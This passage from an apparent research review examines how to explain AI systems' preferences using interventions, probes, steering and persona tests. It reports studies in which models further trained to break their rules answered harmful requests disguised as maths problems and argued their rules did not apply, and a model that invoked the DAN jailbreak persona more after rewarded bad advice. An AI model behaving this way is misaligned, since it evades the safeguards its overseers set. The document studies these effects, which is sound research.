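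Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned in paired choices are not necessarily a safety concern. That follows for risks that depend on the system trying to bring about what it prefers, but not for advice, where a biased judgement can do harm without any motive. A system that ranks people of one nationality above those of another might favour them when recommending aid and still write equally good essays for both groups. The researchers also caution that they left out the most advanced systems because of the cost.

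### Predicting what a user will say

A system's prediction of someone else's words is the behaviour furthest from a choice test. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the coin-toss test by Marks and colleagues, in which a coin decides between two tasks and the user's message breaks off before the result. The study used systems with publicly available parameters and paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones. Each pair had four versions, to balance the order of the tasks and which task was assigned heads.

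Most of the trained systems gave the coin a better than even chance of landing on the side for the harmless task. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, gave that side a probability of about 83%, while Llama 3.1 8B gave it only 54%. The base models mostly gave close to even odds.

To test whether the bias follows the system's preferences, Nguyen asked six of the systems which task in each pair they would prefer to perform. They chose the harmless task every time, so their choices couldn't distinguish one pair from another. Nguyen therefore used the strength of each preference, measured by the log odds of the two answers. For each harmful task, he averaged the strength of the preference against it and the bias in the coin toss over the ten harmless tasks paired with it. The two averages had a pooled correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.46 across individual pairs.

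The correlation was positive in all six systems, but with only ten harmful tasks each, it was statistically significant in just two. Pooling the results gives a p-value below one in a million, but this treats them as 60 separate points even though all six systems were tested on the same ten harmful tasks. If every system has an especially strong preference against one task, that task counts six times. Task severity may also influence both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that the preference causes the bias.

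Nguyen traced when the bias appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. It emerged when the developers trained the system on pairs of chat responses, one marked as better than the other. A sister system, OLMo 3 32B Think, was trained at that stage on comparisons of reasoning quality instead of the assistant's conduct, and it never developed the bias. This supports the training account over imitation of people, because imitation should already have produced some bias in the base model, unless a fair coin hid it there.

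The results also rule out the simplest persona account, in which the assistant's preferences have an effect only when the assistant is speaking. Nguyen argues against another explanation, that the system learned from its training what users are like, because safety training contains many harmful requests and so would push the bias the other way. Further training on bad advice about medicine, sport or finance weakened or reversed the bias, even though the users in that training made only ordinary requests.

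Two explanations remain. The assistant's character may influence the system's predictions of other speakers, or training may have changed the underlying predictor so that the preference is no longer specific to one character. Nguyen suggests training systems to play clearly different characters and checking whether the bias changes with the character.

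## Using interventions when accounts predict equally well

Two accounts sometimes predict the same choices on every item a researcher has. Suppose a system likes six cheeses, including mild cheddar and Colby, and dislikes six others, including Stilton and Roquefort. One account is that the system picks whatever is on a list of approved cheeses. Another is that it favours American products. The liked cheeses all count as American and the disliked ones are all European, so both accounts predict the same choice in all 36 pairs of a liked and a disliked cheese.

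A combined model can't separate the accounts either. Let x₁ be 1 for a cheese on the list and x₂ be 1 for an American cheese, with coefficients b₁ and b₂. In each of the 36 pairs, the two cheeses differ by 1 on both predictors, so the predictions depend only on the sum b₁ + b₂. If the system picks cheddar over Stilton 95% of the time, the sum is about 3, but the data don't determine how much of it comes from each coefficient.

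| Weight on the list (b₁) | Weight on American origin (b₂) | Cheddar over Stilton | Cheddar over Stilton made in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 82% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The last column shows how to distinguish accounts that predict equally well. The researcher changes what one account treats as the cause, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the choices change as that account predicts. Here, the researcher tells the system that all Stilton production has moved to Wisconsin. The size of the change in choices also shows how much weight to give each account. Any news about Stilton might affect the choice, so the test needs a control in which production moves to another part of England.

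A new item, such as an American cheese that isn't on the list, could also separate the accounts here. But no new item can separate accounts that describe the same preferences and differ only in how they explain them. If one account attributes a preference for harmless tasks to training and another attributes it to an assistant character, both may predict the same choices on every task anyone could write. The researcher then has to change the training or the character. Comparing two finished systems that share a base model, as Hung did with Hermes and Llama, is a poor substitute because their later training differs in many ways.

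*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes how an intervention settled a dispute of this kind about animals. Dogs and rats that receive shocks they can't stop later fail to escape shocks they could stop. One account was that they had learned that their actions made no difference. The other was that passivity is the default response to long shocks, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. The accounts made the same predictions for decades of shock experiments, but they differed about what would happen if researchers silenced the brain region thought to suppress passivity while a rat was ending its own shocks. The first account predicted that the rat would still escape later shocks, because it had control and so never learned that its actions made no difference. The rats did learn to end the shocks with the region silenced,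 but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which favoured the second account.

An intervention on a system's history needs a similarly precise control. Schulz and Scheuber point out that comparing a trained system with an untrained copy shows only that the training changed something. To show which part of the training mattered, the control has to be a copy that received the same training without that part.

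### Systems with a planted motive

The cheeses come from a real experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, in which Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained copies of the reasoning system gpt-oss-20b on three "constitutions", documents that describe how the system should behave. All three contained the same five rules, including the cheese preferences and a rule to favour America. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules, another told the system to follow them because its constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America.

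The last two documents imply different answers to the question about Wisconsin. According to the one based on loyalty, the system would think better of a cheese it dislikes if production moved to Wisconsin, while the one based on assignment implies that its preference would stay the same whatever happened to the cheese.

After training, the copies almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company, which the original system rarely did. When asked why, the copy trained on assigned rules cited its constitution, and the copy trained on loyalty cited benefits to America. The match between each copy's explanation and its training is weaker evidence than it looks, because both documents specify how to answer when asked for a reason, and the final stage of training included such questions. Each copy may therefore have learned its explanation separately from its choices.

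The motive made little difference to other behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues gave the copies further training that rewarded breaking the rules, for example by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The three kinds of copy ended up about equally harmful, and argued about equally often that their rule against harm didn't apply. The original training was run only once for each constitution, so small differences between motives would be hard to distinguish from chance.

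The further training often weakened the preference for America, while the cheese preference mostly survived. No constitution was consistently better than the others at preserving preferences. If the America preference also weakened and the cheese preference survived in the copy trained on loyalty, its cheese preference doesn't seem to depend on that loyalty, even though the copy explained it that way.

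Researchers can check the methods for comparing accounts by planting known motives in AI systems. Nobody knows the correct account of an ordinary system's preferences, so nobody can tell how often a method picks the wrong one. A researcher could train many copies of a system on different motives, hide the labels, and count how often another team identifies the right motive from the copies' choices. Including several copies trained on the same motive would show how often the team finds differences that aren't there.

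The check works only if training made the motive a cause of the copy's choices. The researcher knows what each copy read, but a copy that read about loyalty to America may have just memorized which cheeses to favor, so running the Wisconsin test first is safer. If the copy's opinion of Stilton rises as its document implies, the researcher has good evidence of the true account and can use that copy to check other methods, such as asking it for its reasons.

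### Telling a copy instead of training it

Even when training changes a system's choices, the system may only be doing what any reader of the training material would expect. A language model has learned from text how people with various histories behave, and it can extend the pattern to its own case. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation and propose a control for it, the *told copy*. The researcher takes a copy of the system from before the training and, instead of training it, puts the training examples or a description of the training history in its prompt, where the text stays during the test.

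If a copy that was only given a description changes its choices in the same way as the trained system, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading the description. If the copy's choices don't change, the training did something that the description didn't, unless the copy is too small to make use of a long description. The researcher therefore first has to show that the copy can use such a description on a separate task.

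Researchers could add this control to the money game that Kumar and colleagues' retrained copies played. They would put some of the documents about exploitative users in the prompt of a copy that had not been retrained, then have it play the same game. If it sent as little money as the retrained copies did, their behavior would not be evidence that retraining had given the system a lasting distrust of people.

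For the cheese preferences, the told copy would almost certainly match the trained one, because Khursheed and colleagues made part of their training data by having the original system answer questions with the constitution in its prompt. Comparing the two copies would be more informative for behaviour that the constitution doesn't mention.

Giving a copy of the system a description of the training, but not the training itself, doesn't test the persona account. Rewards can strengthen a character that the system learned from human writing, even if no description of the training would evoke that character. Schulz and Scheuber cite a reasoning system that mentioned DAN, a rule-breaking character from internet jailbreaks, more often in its reasoning after being rewarded for incorrect advice. Testing the persona account requires another copy that is told to play the character but is given neither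 that training nor a description of it.

When the change comes from text in the prompt rather than from training, Schulz and Scheuber instead ask AI systems from other developers to forecast the result. They tried this on a study where GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, then lower after reading a relaxation text. Three systems predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader, so the original result can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited ruled out extrapolation.

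### Reading preferences from internal activity

A researcher can also intervene inside a system without changing its prompt or training, but must first find something inside it that might drive its choices. Gilg and colleagues looked for this in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

Gilg and colleagues started with 6,000 tasks, including real requests to chatbots, competition maths problems and harmful requests. The systems chose one task from each pair they were given and had to complete it. The researchers then used a Thurstonian model to give each task a utility. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes repeating this procedure three times on Gemma. The new utilities correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so they were stable enough to be worth explaining.

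Next, Gilg and colleagues showed the system one task at a time and recorded its internal activity at the end of the text. This activity is a list of several thousand numbers, x. They looked for the weights w that best predicted the task's utility:

predicted utility = w · x + b

A formula like this is called a linear probe. Its weights also define a direction in the system's activity, so a researcher can push the activity along that direction and see how the choices change. Gilg and colleagues fitted the probe to 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to adjust it, and tested it on the remaining 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. For Gemma, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 on new tasks and 0.834 on topics left out of the fitting. In the earlier report, a probe with a similar correlation correctly predicted 77% of choices between two new tasks.

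If a system likes maths and dislikes harmful requests, a probe could predict its choices well just by recognizing the kind of task. To test this, Gilg and colleagues changed the preference and kept the task the same, by adding sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the subject of the added sentence, the change in the probe's prediction correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the system's choices. In a finer test, they gave Gemma two ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence about an interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task related to that interest had the largest change in predicted utility out of 50 tasks.

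Adding or subtracting the direction, which is called steering, almost completely determined Gemma's choices, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect. The earlier report had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs on which Gemma was already undecided. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and one likely reason for the smaller shift is that the earlier report used a direction fitted at layer 31, while the later study found that steering worked best at layer 23. A weak effect may therefore mean only that the researcher intervened at the wrong layer.

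Steering had little effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better than Gemma's. Steering changed Qwen's chance of choosing a task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma at a similar strength. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but it shows that a direction can predict preferences accurately even when steering along it barely changes choices.

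### A single ranking beneath the personas

If a system has one ranking that persists beneath its personas, that ranking might still be detectable inside it while it plays a character with different tastes. Gilg and colleagues looked for this in Gemma by comparing the default assistant with each of six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has experiences, and the evil character mentioned earlier.

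They applied the probe fitted to the assistant's choices to Gemma's activity while it played the evil character. If the probe could detect only what the assistant would like, its predictions should have correlated with the evil character's preferences no better than the assistant's own preferences did (−0.146, as given earlier). The actual correlation was weak but positive, at 0.243. When they fitted a probe to each of the seven characters and applied it to the other six, the probe beat the equivalent baseline in all 42 combinations.

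Steering carried over much better. Adding the assistant's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over the six personas.

These results suggest that the personas share part of the mechanism for marking a task as attractive. They can still rank tasks differently, because the same internal signal can mark a poem as attractive in one persona and a threatening letter as attractive in another.

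Gilg and colleagues also looked for direct signs of a hidden ranking. If the assistant's preferences persisted beneath the other personas, a probe fitted to one persona and applied to another should make errors that lean towards the assistant's preferences. The errors leaned much more towards the first persona's. After accounting for the second persona's real preferences, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and at 0.29 with the assistant's. When the researchers accounted for both personas, the assistant's preferences matched what remained of the predictions slightly less well than the mathematician's did. They conclude that there is no clear sign of a single set of preferences beneath the personas. However, the test would miss a hidden ranking that resembled none of the seven characters.

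Even the shared mechanism may not generalize very far. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen instead of prompting for it, the correlation was −0.10 between the assistant's probe and the character's preferences, and 0.05 between the character's probe and the assistant's preferences. But in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe outperformed the baseline for all 11 trained characters. The result for prompted cruelty also changed between the two versions of the project. The earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for a sadist who shared a name with the later study's evil character.

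### Preference or obedience to the prompt

The direction may affect preference, or it may only control how closely the system follows its persona instructions, which would explain why it works for every persona. Gilg and colleagues point out that these explanations make different predictions for the evil character. If adding the direction increased obedience, the character should choose the harmful task more often, regardless of which task the researchers added it to. Instead, the choice followed the steered task, even when that task was benign and the instructions told the character to despise it.

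They offer other evidence against obedience. Moving the persona instructions to an earlier message hardly weakened the steering, which still shifted the evil character's choices between about 10% and 90%. They also fitted the probe without any persona prompt, and it worked on the Llama characters, whose traits came from training.

In another test, the prompt gave the system conflicting tastes, such as a love of maths and a dislike of cheese, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. Those instructions don't determine whether the system should like the task, so obedience alone can't explain its choice. Changes in the probe's predictions still correlated at 0.88 with changes in the system's choices.

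Together these tests make simple obedience an unlikely explanation. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't exclude every explanation based on instructions, or the possibility that steering makes a task stand out in the prompt. A system that picks whatever stands out would also choose the steered task. Researchers could check for this by asking the system which task it would rather avoid. It should name the other task if the direction represents preference, but the steered one if the direction only makes a task stand out.

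### Hiding the social side of a money game

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used three kinds of intervention on the same behaviour. They had ten systems with publicly available parameters play the dictator game, in which one player decides what share p of a sum to offer another. In their version, the first player keeps everything if the other refuses, so a selfish player has no reason to offer anything. Most of the systems offered close to half. To describe this, Cook and colleagues used a standard formula for aversion to inequality:

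v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the player keeps. The other terms are penalties for having more than the other player (α) or less (β). Below an even split, offering one more percentage point reduces the player's share by 1 point and the inequality by 2, so the player benefits from offering more if α is above 0.5. After converting the logarithms in the paper, the estimates of α were between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the systems and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so there was no variation from which to estimate α. A typical human value is about 0.42.

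A system may offer an even split because it dislikes inequality, or because it recognizes a famous experiment and gives the answer it associates with fairness. Some of the systems cited the research literature when they explained their offers. Both accounts predict an even split in the standard game, so that result doesn't show that a system dislikes inequality.

Cook and colleagues therefore disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader could offer a bank-like buyer a discount of p, with the same payoffs as before. The offers moved towards zero, and in both Llama 4 systems they fell to zero. They should have stayed the same if only the payoffs mattered, as in the formula.

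So aversion to unequal payoffs can't explain the sharing by itself. But the new version also replaced a fellow player with an institution, so the result doesn't establish that recognising the experiment explains it. People also share less with distant strangers, and a system could have learned this from them. Describing the same trade as a deal between two neighbours would hide the experiment while keeping the recipient personal.

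Personas changed sharing much less. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, with details such as age, job, city and temperament. In the paper's table, the choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers (the text gives 69%) but less than 6% in each of the other six systems.

This is not strong evidence against the persona account. A profile of a friendly secretary from Dallas doesn't specify how much she would share, and if most of the 60 people would offer about half, the account predicts little variation. Gilg and colleagues used personas with explicit tastes, which provided a clearer test. Cook and colleagues' profiles would provide a fair test if human readers first predicted each person's offer.

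Changing the system's role had a large effect in some cases. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended an offer of about 1% when advising the first player, but offered about 44% when the prompt described the game in the third person and told it to be that player.

The last intervention changed the system's internal activity. Cook and colleagues used the currency version to write pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "rationally optimizing" in one and "fair and equitable" in the other, and measured the difference in activity between them. They then pushed the system's activity along that difference in the standard game. Pushing it one way moved offers towards zero, and pushing it the other way moved them towards half.

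### Limits of steering and probes

Steering can create a disposition that wasn't there before. Gemma 3 offered nothing in the standard game, but very strong steering pushed it towards an even split. This doesn't mean Gemma 3 had a hidden wish to share. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B long business documents with no ethical problems, which it normally never flagged. When they subtracted their direction from part of the text, the model reported ethical problems 49% of the time.

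It also matters how the direction was computed. Schulz and Scheuber note that a direction computed from descriptions of a trait may represent a character that the system learned from text. Cook and colleagues computed theirs from words about fairness and self-interest, so it may make the system act like a fair or selfish person without helping to explain why it normally shares. Gilg and colleagues derived their direction from the system's actual choices, which makes it a better candidate for what drives those choices.

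Researchers can test whether normal choices depend on a direction by removing it. When Gilg and colleagues did this, Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75–96% the same. Gemma can evidently choose without the direction, even though adding it can override a choice. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions at once, so this one isn't essential. They also allow that removing any single direction may be too small a change to show anything, which could be tested by removing several together.

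A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with preference. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe only to choices between tasks, yet it separated true statements from false ones. It may detect a broader kind of approval that applies to both true statements and attractive tasks.

In another experiment, the researchers copied Gemma's activity from the end of one prompt into a run with the same two tasks in the opposite order, and Gemma's choice switched about 84% of the time. When the second run contained two unrelated tasks, the choice still switched about 31% of the time. The copied activity therefore encoded which position to pick as well as a preference for a certain task.

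A combined test would guard against both problems. In the cheese example, a researcher could fit a probe to choices between other foods and then tell the system that Stilton production has moved to Wisconsin. If the account based on American products is right, both the probe's prediction for Stilton and how often the system chooses it should rise. News of a move within England should change neither. Removing the directions that carry the prediction should reduce the effect of the Wisconsin news on the choices without impairing the system's other abilities.
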